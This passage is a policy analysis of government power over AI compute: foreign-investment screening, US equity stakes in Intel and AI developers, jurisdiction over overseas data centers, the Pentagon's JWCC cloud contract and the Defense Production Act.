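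The policy also promised a fast track for foreign investors, which has not opened. CFIUS announced the plan in May 2025 and tested a questionnaire with frequent filers (Brooks, 2026, *CFIUS Seeks Comment On Known Investor Program*). In February 2026, the Treasury asked for public comments on the plan, now called the Known Investor Program. By September, an official said the US expected to introduce it in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

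Under the draft rules, an investor must have submitted at least three deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to submit another within a year. The investor would give CFIUS details of its structure, managers and partners in advance, which could speed up later reviews. According to Barker (2026), in *Treasury Department Provides Additional Information*, the tests include whether governments or companies from adversary countries, including China and Russia, own part of the investor or have rights in it. Gulf funds that also do business in China may find these the hardest to meet.

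Members would still have to file, and Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026) notes that the program would not guarantee a result. It would shorten the wait but would not expand what an investor may control. Separately, investors from a few "excepted" countries, such as Canada, already get lighter treatment, but the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Singapore are not among those countries.

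### The US government's stake in Intel

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. According to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026), $5.7 billion of that came from unused grants under the Chips Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. The rest came from a program for secure military chips. The government therefore got its shares mostly with money it had already promised to Intel.

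Intel's announcement described the U.S. government's stake as passive. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By late October 2026, its shares were worth roughly $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

One term does give the government influence over Intel's strategy. The government can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of the business that makes chips for other companies. Intel can still sell that business, but at the October share price of about $95, a sale would let the government gain around $18 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

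The government has other sources of power over Intel besides its stake. Trump called for the chief executive's resignation a few weeks before the deal, when the government owned no shares.

### Stakes in AI developers

The US government's stake in Intel became a model for much larger proposals. In June 2026, Trump confirmed reports that officials were discussing stakes in the leading AI developers. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund that could pay dividends to American households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

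In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that all leading AI companies give the US government a 5 percent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's share would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about such a stake. Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. No deal had been announced by the time of that interview.

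A 5 percent stake would not let the government decide what OpenAI's machines run. Even a 50 percent stake in Anthropic might not give it that control unless Congress also changed the voting rules, because the founders' share outvotes all the ordinary shares together on most matters.

### Do public stakes protect the public?

The main argument for public stakes is that taxpayers would share in the gains from technology that may put some of them out of work. The Intel deal partly supports this argument. By late October the government was about $32 billion ahead on its shares, which it would not have received if it had paid the money as grants. But one successful investment is weak evidence of how the next will do, and taxpayers would also share the losses if AI companies fell in value.

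A second argument is that a government can use ownership to protect public interests that a company would neglect, such as keeping chip production in the United States. The clause on Intel's factories does this without giving officials a say in daily business. But a law or a grant condition could do the same and would be easier for the public to see.

Critics worry about how ownership would affect the government. Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials who co-own AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and general rules. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the 5 percent offer as a payment to avoid political attacks, so the company might be buying influence over the government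 as much as the government is gaining influence over the company.

The objection about mixed roles is the strongest of these, and it applies whether or not the government has voting rights. The Commerce Department manages the Intel stake and also decides which chips Intel's competitors may export. With 5 percent of OpenAI, the government would gain $5 billion from every $100 billion added to the company's value, including value added by weak regulation. Taking the same percentage from every large developer, as Altman suggested, would remove the reason to favor one of them over another. Officials would still have a reason to favor these companies over smaller rivals and to avoid safety rules that would cost the companies money.

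An independent fund with its own managers could reduce the conflict, but the US government has not set one up for the stakes it already holds. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". The government had announced 43 deals by late October, and analysts say the legal authority for some of them is untested.

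## Which government is in charge when a data center stands in one country and its operator in another?

Both governments usually have some power over the data center. The host country can enter it, cut its electricity or seize it. The operator's home country can order the company to hand over data stored there or drop a customer. The US government also claims some authority over data centers that use American-designed chips, whoever owns or runs them.

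### Two legal claims

A state's strongest legal claim is over what happens on its territory. A data center in Frankfurt must follow German law, whoever owns it. International law also lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, so the United States can make rules for what Amazon does in Frankfurt. Lawyers call these the territorial principle and the nationality principle.

The two claims differ most in how a state can enforce them. German police can enter the Frankfurt building but American police can't, so the US government has to act on what it can reach at home, such as Amazon's headquarters, executives and bank accounts. That is usually enough to make a company obey, because it has far more to lose at home than in any one foreign country.

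The operator's home country has a less direct claim when a local subsidiary runs the data center, because a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. The home government then has to order the parent company to act, and the result depends on whether the parent can make the subsidiary comply.

### A review of 775 data centers

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often a foreign government could claim jurisdiction over a data center based on nationality. They searched 193 countries for data center projects and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries. The list includes planned sites and runs through the third quarter of 2024.

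The researchers used an AI search tool to find most of the projects and checked each entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud service. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used reported investment, which totaled $360 billion, as a stand-in for computing capacity.

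| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects accounted for almost half of the investment. Their true share of the investment could be higher, because more than a third of it has no identified operator, and US companies account for about 75 percent of the remainder. It could also be lower, because public information on data centers in China is scarce and few of those sites are likely to have American operators.

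Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could reach. They start with a Synergy Research Group estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, which gives 76 percent. For AI data centers, they get 80 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which comes from Synergy's count of hyperscale data centers. Those centers do much besides AI. If 75 percent of AI compute is on American soil, as the study of AI supercomputers cited earlier found, the same method gives 89 percent.

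Richardson and colleagues call an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", meaning a legal basis for a claim, but they do not say that the US government controls this compute. They note that several governments may have claims on the same site. Whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. They expect the United States to have to negotiate with host countries. They conclude more firmly that hosting a data center doesn't guarantee a country's independence if a foreign company runs it.

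### Orders for data held abroad

The best-known American law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. US prosecutors had a warrant for them, but Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply abroad. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider under US jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

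Investigators still need the usual legal process, such as a warrant for the content of messages. If the customer is not American and doesn't live in the United States, the provider can ask a court to cancel an order when obeying it would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. The European Union has none, so a company in the EU may have to choose between violating an American order and violating European data law.

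The act applies to data that the provider controls, and a foreign provider with enough business in the United States can also fall under it. An American provider may have nothing readable to hand over if the customer holds the encryption keys, since the act doesn't require companies to be able to decrypt. An order could cover files that an AI developer stores with a cloud company, probably including its models. But the act covers only disclosure, so it doesn't let investigators stop the machines or reassign them.

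### Export rules that follow the chips

The US government can attach conditions to a license to export advanced chips, such as limits on who may use them, security requirements and regular reports. These conditions bind foreign owners too. The US claims this authority because the chips are American in origin or use American technology, so it applies wherever the data center is and whichever country the operator comes from. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

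In November, the Commerce Department's BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on remote access that extends this claim from shipping chips to renting them out. The rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

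The threshold is low, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100s by a calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips need roughly one megawatt of server power. Operators must also add up capacity across sites that share work as one system, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

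Suppose the invented campus is in Malaysia and the same American cloud company runs it. The chips arrived legally, and a year later the company rents 2,000 H100s to an AI developer with a Chinese parent. Although the chips haven't moved, the rule treats the new use as a transfer that needs a US license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule binds whoever has the hardware, including an operator that played no part in importing it, and makes no exception for sites that American companies run.

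Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, if the exporter reports them.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the stalled Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the authority it now claims to have already. WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing statutes support all of the rule. Even if a foreign operator won that argument in court, Nvidia might still refuse to sell to it.

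### What the host country keeps

The host country issues the building and environmental permits, licenses the power supply and taxes the business. Its police and courts can enter the site if they have the authority local law requires. It can also demand information. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

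The host government can also take the property. International law generally allows this for a public purpose if the state doesn't discriminate and pays compensation, and many investment treaties let the owner claim damages in arbitration. The owner might get money years later but probably wouldn't get the machines back.

However, seizing a data center doesn't give the host country a working cloud service. The operator could lock its control plane from abroad, and its customers could withdraw their encryption keys. Like a lender that repossesses chips, the host would need someone to run the equipment. It would also probably lose access to new American chips. A host that wants to use the compute for years has good reason to bargain with the operator before taking the site.

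### Three Gulf projects

In the Gulf, the host state is also an investor. Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi, is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus. The Decoder reports that the Emirati AI company G42 is funding the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42.

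| | Stargate UAE | Microsoft's cloud in the UAE | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | G42 for the buildings; unclear for the chips | Microsoft for the cloud, with some buildings from a G42 company | The Saudi sovereign wealth fund, as main shareholder |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft | Humain, with American partners on some projects |
| Users | OpenAI, and US and approved cloud companies on the wider campus | Microsoft's customers, including G42 | Humain's customers, and xAI at a planned 500-megawatt site |
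| Who may inspect | UAE authorities; US officials if the UAE agrees | The same, and Microsoft can monitor its own machines | Saudi authorities; US officials if Saudi Arabia agrees |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's official account of the Abu Dhabi campus, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a plan to reserve the compute for US hyperscalers and approved cloud companies. The two governments commit to strengthening checks on customers together, and G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. These are promises in a press release. The enforceable terms are more likely to be in contracts and export licenses, which US law generally keeps confidential.

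Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also made security commitments in a separate agreement, which they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The US and UAE governments helped shape it. The companies described the agreement as binding but did not publish its text with the announcement. Because the commitments are between companies, Microsoft would presumably have to enforce them first, while the US government's own power comes from chip licenses.

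Humain, which Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman, has no comparable public agreement with an American cloud company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 to each receive up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, subject to security and reporting requirements. Humain can therefore own advanced chips and run them itself, but it needs American approval to get more.

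US officials can't enter any of these sites without the host's consent. A license condition can make access more likely, because a company or government that turned inspectors away would risk losing future shipments.

### Data centers in the Iran war

The host also has to defend the site. American ownership did not protect Amazon's Gulf data centers from the Iranian strikes of March 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that drones attacked the one in Bahrain directly, while other accounts say a nearby strike damaged it.

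In April, an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cites a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the large campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. The National adds that the plan includes underground facilities, air defenses and duplicate power and cooling. Each extra site needs its own grid connection and backup generators, and training works less well when the chips are far apart.

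The 200-megawatt first phase is going ahead and was due by the end of 2026. El Colombiano describes it as almost finished, but The National calls its progress unclear.

### European "sovereign clouds"

European governments worry less about attack than about American orders. US companies have responded with sovereign clouds, which promise to keep data and operations under local control. There are two main kinds:

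- In the first, the American company still owns the service. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026, with its own German company, staff who live in the EU, and systems separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud.
- In the second, a European company owns the service and runs American software. Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud in France, and S3NS, which Thales controls, offers Google's.

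Critics say the first kind does not solve the main problem, because the American parent can still receive an order. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened. France's strictest security label for cloud services limits non-European ownership of the provider to 24 percent for one shareholder and 39 percent in total, so a subsidiary of Amazon or Microsoft cannot qualify.

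Critics also fear that a provider could stop the service. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that companies selling sovereignty as a product get to define it on their own terms. They compare these offers to the twentieth-century concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East and left the host states with formal sovereignty but limited control. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to extract a resource and AI companies present themselves as supplying one.

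European ownership protects better against US demands for data than against a cutoff of service. Bleu and S3NS have no American parent that a US court could order to produce their data, but they need updates from Microsoft and Google and chips that fall under US export rules.

### Compulsory powers in China, the EU and the UK

Other governments also have laws that could apply to compute. Most were not written for AI clusters, so how far they apply is partly open to interpretation.

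| | Access to data or systems | Power over the machines |
|---|---|---|
| China | The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work | Intelligence officers may requisition communications equipment and premises, and a 2010 law allows the state to requisition civilian property during defense mobilization |
| EU | Under the Data Act, public bodies can demand data from companies in a public emergency | No general EU power to take over a data center; member states have their own requisition laws |
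| UK | The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers require communications providers, including some abroad, to maintain the ability to give access | Under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations to requisition property, which lapse after 30 days unless renewed |

China's powers are the broadest, and they matter outside China because Chinese companies run data centers abroad. In the 775-site review, these companies' foreign sites, mostly in Africa and South Asia, made up 6 percent of projects but only 1 percent of investment. The Chinese government could give the parent company an order, although the host country might resist it.

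The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to guard non-personal data in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. In the UK, the National Security and Investment Act of 2021 lets ministers block or reverse purchases of data infrastructure.

### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He had not yet told his staff, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. He singled out a planned data center in Finland, which he said he would not allow, and argued that China would otherwise "take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

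Trump gave no rate, date or legal basis for the tax he threatened. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that Congress holds the power to tax, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Two days after the threat, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had not spoken to the president about it.

The threat fits poorly with the administration's other policies. In 2025 the administration presented the Abu Dhabi campus as a home for US hyperscalers. If American companies stopped building abroad, foreign companies would probably build some of the sites instead. The US government could not give orders to those sites' operators and would have to rely on controls over chips. Richardson and colleagues instead suggest encouraging American companies to keep running data centers in strategic places.

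NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties* reports that Microsoft's Brad Smith was open to discussing whether training of the most advanced models should stay in the United States. But he said ordinary cloud services have to run near their customers: "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey."

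## How much computing capacity is reserved for defense and intelligence, and who runs it?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle own and run the machines behind the Pentagon's main cloud contract, including those that hold secret and top-secret data. The Pentagon decides who may use them and for what, and it can order changes at a few hours' notice. The public figures can't be added up to give total reserved capacity, because some are dollars ordered and others are gigawatts planned, and some details are classified. The largest plan covered here is Amazon's, for nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its government regions, which is slightly less than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

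### Forms of reserved capacity

A cloud region is a group of data centers that can back each other up, and some regions serve only government work. Amazon says it opened the first of its GovCloud regions in 2011. Many agencies share these regions for sensitive but unclassified work. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* describes the company's government regions as physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud. Amazon added a Top Secret region in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. The Top Secret region is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet.

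The military also has computers on its own sites. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides the Pentagon's IT services, operates a private cloud called Stratus and ten data centers in the United States and overseas. Perez writes in *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* that more than 1,500 people work on the agency's cloud and data center operations. Units in the field use tactical edge devices, computers that keep working with a poor connection or none.

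The Energy Department owns several of the world's fastest supercomputers. One of them, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly simulates nuclear weapons.

The table shows the usual arrangements, which can vary from one order to another.

| Form | Owner of the machines | Employer of the operators | Holder of the encryption keys | Who decides priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
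| Shared government region | Cloud company | Cloud company | Usually the agency, through a system the company runs | The company divides the capacity, and each agency ranks its own work |
| Secret or Top Secret region | Cloud company | Cloud company, using staff with security clearances | Usually the agency, partly on hardware the government supplies | The company divides the capacity, and each agency ranks its own work |
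| Military data center | The government | The government and its contractors | The government | The agency that runs it |
| Tactical edge device | The cloud company or the military, depending on the order | The military | The military | The unit that has it |
| Government supercomputer | The government | The contractor that runs the laboratory | The laboratory | The Energy Department and its laboratories |

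### The Pentagon's security levels

The Pentagon rates cloud services by impact level, which reflects the most sensitive data they may hold. The department has dropped levels 1 and 3.

| Level | Data |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs little protection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems |
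| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

DISA checks each service and grants it a provisional authorization for a particular level. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for example, lists its authorizations at levels 2, 4 and 5. At level 6, the data must stay on dedicated cloud infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Top Secret work is above the scale and falls under separate policies, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025).

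A DISA official said in AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) that most of the work under the Pentagon's joint cloud contract is at levels 5 and 6. The contract's work therefore runs mostly on the more restricted machines.

### How the joint cloud contract works

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract began in December 2022. It replaced JEDI, a single-company contract that the Pentagon canceled in 2021 after a long dispute over the award.

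JWCC works like a price list with a spending limit. Amazon's copy of the contract, Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), shows a limit of $9 billion, but the four companies share that ceiling. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud* reports that the government guaranteed each of them only $100,000. It committed no other money until it placed orders, which happens in four steps:

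1. A military unit or agency describes what it needs, often with a DISA tool that drafts the paperwork.
2. The four companies can compete for the work.
3. A contracting officer places a task order and commits money to it. Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret services have separate order lines.
4. The unit's staff choose services from the winning company's catalog and start them through its online portal.

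The process up to the award takes an average of 45 business days. Competition can be limited. Amazon was the only bidder for a Missile Defense Agency order worth about $398 million over two and a half years, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). In June, the Department of the Navy (2026) instead placed an order with each of the four companies, partly to reduce "single point dependencies".

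By June 2026, the Pentagon had placed 205 task orders with a lifecycle value of just over $7.2 billion, DISA's Jeff Marshall said in MeriTalk's *DISA's Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) put the amount the government had obligated, or legally committed, at about $1 billion in September, with 55 percent going to Amazon and 28 percent to Microsoft. The $7.2 billion presumably includes later years of orders that the government has not yet funded.

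Neither figure can be converted into a number of AI chips, because the orders also cover storage, ordinary servers, software and support.

The contract's last option year ends in late 2027. In September 2026, DISA asked for bids on a successor, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, with a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. Only US-based hyperscale cloud companies can compete, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. Marshall expected to award it between July and September 2027, which leaves little room for delay before the current contract ends. A companion contract, Premier, would admit smaller cloud companies, so neoclouds could sell computing capacity to the military directly.

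The Pentagon has reserved little capacity through the joint contract itself. Its $100,000 guarantee gives Amazon no reason to build capacity in advance, unlike Anthropic's $110 billion commitment. Individual task orders may guarantee more, but otherwise the cloud companies decide how much government capacity to build.

### Announced, built and classified capacity

Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It planned to start building in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. The defense and intelligence share is unknown because the announcement doesn't divide the capacity among the three, and civilian agencies also use GovCloud.

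Amazon presents the $50 billion as its own investment, not as a government order. The sum is more than twice the ceiling of JWCC's successor, which several companies will probably share. Amazon also sells to the government through other contracts, but to fill 1.3 gigawatts it would need much larger government orders than it has received through JWCC. Amazon may therefore spend much less than the full amount, which it describes as "up to" $50 billion.

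The Energy Department is offering federal land for private data centers. It identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later chose four, which it lists as Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. By October 2025, it had asked companies for proposals for all but Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

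In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, in South Carolina. Amentum proposes a one-gigawatt data center and about two gigawatts of on-site generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. The selection is not a final lease award (NNSA 2026).

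The government would lease out the Savannah River site rather than buy computing there. It could reserve a share of the computing capacity in the lease, but the announcement doesn't mention one. The site shouldn't be counted as government compute unless the final terms include such a share.

The table compares these plans with one government supercomputer and two commercial fleets. The first two conversions assume OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025.

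| Capacity | Status | Power | H100-equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's government expansion | Announced | nearly 1.3 GW | about 1.2 million | US government customers |
| Savannah River | Lease under negotiation in July 2026 | 1 GW | about 0.9 million | The developer's customers |
| El Capitan | Running | about 0.03 GW | about 44,000 | Nuclear weapons laboratories |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Running | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | OpenAI |
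| Anthropic, end of 2025 | Running | 1.4 GW | 1.19 million | Anthropic |

These conversions are rough because newer chips will do more computing per watt by the time the sites open, and Amazon may use some of the power for its own Trainium chips or for conventional supercomputing. Commercial fleets are also growing, so a government region that matches Anthropic's 2025 fleet will be a smaller share of the world total when it opens than that fleet was in 2025.

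Measured in H100-equivalents, El Capitan has about a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX. That comparison understates El Capitan's value to the government, because weapons simulations need high-precision arithmetic, which H100-equivalents do not measure.

Spending shows a similar gap. Once SpaceX is delivering in full, Anthropic will pay it $1 billion about every ten days, as much as the Pentagon had obligated under JWCC. But the military also buys cloud services in other ways. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, a repost of a Pentagon list, includes a $581 million award to Amazon for the Air Force's Cloud One program, which may be separate from JWCC. Intelligence agencies have their own contracts, including one for which the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle in 2020. Its orders are largely secret.

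Pentagon officials should know much more about JWCC than outsiders. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* requires each company to report monthly how many processor cores the military is using, how many are free, and how the military's use compares with the company's total capacity. Companies must mark the reports according to the Pentagon's classification rules.

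### Who controls the machines under JWCC

The work statement requires the cloud company, not the Pentagon, to keep control of the machines. It defines control as unrestricted physical access plus the ability to carry out the government's orders within eight hours. The orders can include changes to the company's own equipment to fix a serious security flaw or meet a national security need. A company that loses this control can lose the contract.

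The company supplies the buildings, equipment and staff. The government may not supervise the staff directly, but it can decide who is eligible to work there. Staff generally have to be US citizens, those who handle classified services need clearances, and officials can ask the company to remove someone even if that person has a clearance. The government can also inspect the sites and send teams certified by the National Security Agency to test the systems by attacking them.

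Military administrators can switch cloud services on and off for their own users, but the work statement separates the part of the cloud that users can reach from a "management plane" that they cannot reach. The company could therefore use the management plane to stop a military workload, though doing so without a legal reason would break the contract and could end its government business.

### Could the government run them alone?

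Hackers and foreign governments can't reach an isolated region over the public internet, and everyone with access has been through a background check. Each company must also offer at least three data centers at every classification level. Two of them must be at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids, so a single attack or power failure is unlikely to shut down all the data centers.

The government would still struggle to run a region without the company that built it, because it would need people who know the software. DISA has its own data center staff, but running Stratus is different from running Amazon's control plane. Marshall told MeriTalk that DISA would no longer "hand over the keys to the kingdom" to industry and would manage mature systems itself. That is an intention, and under the work statement the companies still run the commercial clouds.

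The military also depends on the company for software updates. The work statement calls for "commercial parity", meaning that a service at any classification level should work like the version the company sells to the public. This lets the military reuse code and hire people who already know the product, but it also ties secret systems to the company's commercial software. An air-gapped region could keep running for a while without updates, but it would miss security fixes that only the company can write.

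Having four suppliers helps the Pentagon if one fails or refuses to cooperate, as long as another can take over the work. That isn't always possible at the highest classification levels. DISA (2024) justified an order without full competition for a Top Secret hybrid cloud at Fort Meade, Maryland, on the grounds that only one responsible source existed.

Government-owned supercomputers don't depend on cloud companies, but they still depend on chipmakers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built El Capitan with AMD processors, so the Energy Department needs both companies for spare parts, low-level software and the next generation of hardware. Amazon's planned expansion will use chips from Amazon and Nvidia. The companies that make AI models can also constrain the government, as the Pentagon found in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

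The Pentagon can't rely on its spending to keep cloud companies cooperative. By September 2026, it had obligated $564 million to Amazon under JWCC, or about $150 million a year, while Amazon's cloud business brings in more than $100 billion a year. Other defense and intelligence contracts add to that, but probably not enough to make the government one of Amazon's most important customers. If a company refused to cooperate, the government would have to rely mainly on its legal powers.

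## Could the US government take over or redirect compute in an emergency?

The US government could probably use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make a cloud company serve it ahead of other customers. Taking over a data center would be much harder, because the act no longer includes a power to seize property, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the president could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The two closest tests in 2026 involved an oil pipeline and an AI developer's contract, so applying the law to a cluster of AI chips requires some inference.

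### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, with seven main parts. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress kept three parts when it first renewed the act in 1953 and let the rest expire, including Title II, the power to requisition property. Powers over wages, prices, labor disputes and consumer loans also expired.

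Title I survived, and it matters most for compute. It contains three powers:

- Priority: the government can require a company to fill defense contracts before its other contracts.
- Compelled acceptance: a company that is capable of doing the work can be made to take the contract in the first place.
- Allocation: the president can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as the national defense requires.

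Renting out computing time fits these terms well. The act defines facilities to include most buildings and the services that go with using them, and it defines services to include work needed to use critical technology. Title III, the third part of the act still in force, covers loans, purchases and subsidies. The government could use it to pay for new compute of its own but not to compel anyone to supply it.

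The president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency. He has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the act defines national defense to include energy, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Pentagon puts priority ratings on its purchases every day, mostly for parts and equipment.

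### Limits on the power

Under Commerce Department regulations, a priority order carries one of two ratings. DO orders come before all unrated work, and the rarer DX orders come before DO orders. A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It can't reject an order on the grounds that it has already promised the capacity to a commercial customer. If it can't meet the date for other reasons, it must offer the earliest date it can. It can't charge more than it would charge an ordinary customer.

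A supplier may refuse in a few cases, two of which matter for AI. It can refuse if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A cloud company couldn't use the second exception, since renting out machines is its business. A technology company that kept a whole data center for its own models might be able to, and the government would then have to use allocation.

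Under the regulations, allocation is a fallback for when priority orders would not secure enough supply or would disrupt the economy too much. It can be a set-aside, which reserves part of a company's capacity for defense orders, or a directive, which requires a company to do something or stop doing it. The government might therefore be able to issue a directive to a company running a cluster in a way it considered dangerous, but it would have to tie the directive to the national defense.

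Before using Title I of the Defense Production Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship for civilian buyers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires it only for controlling general civilian distribution. Rationing AI chips across the country would need the finding, while an order for part of one cluster probably would not.

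The priority power also excludes employment contracts, so the government can order a company to do the work but can't order its engineers to stay. Anyone who willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, so most of the pressure to comply comes from the prison term and the government's right to seek a court order.

### An expiry date in December

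Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Those parts were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but section 2004 of a stopgap spending act extended them to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The spending act became law on September 2.

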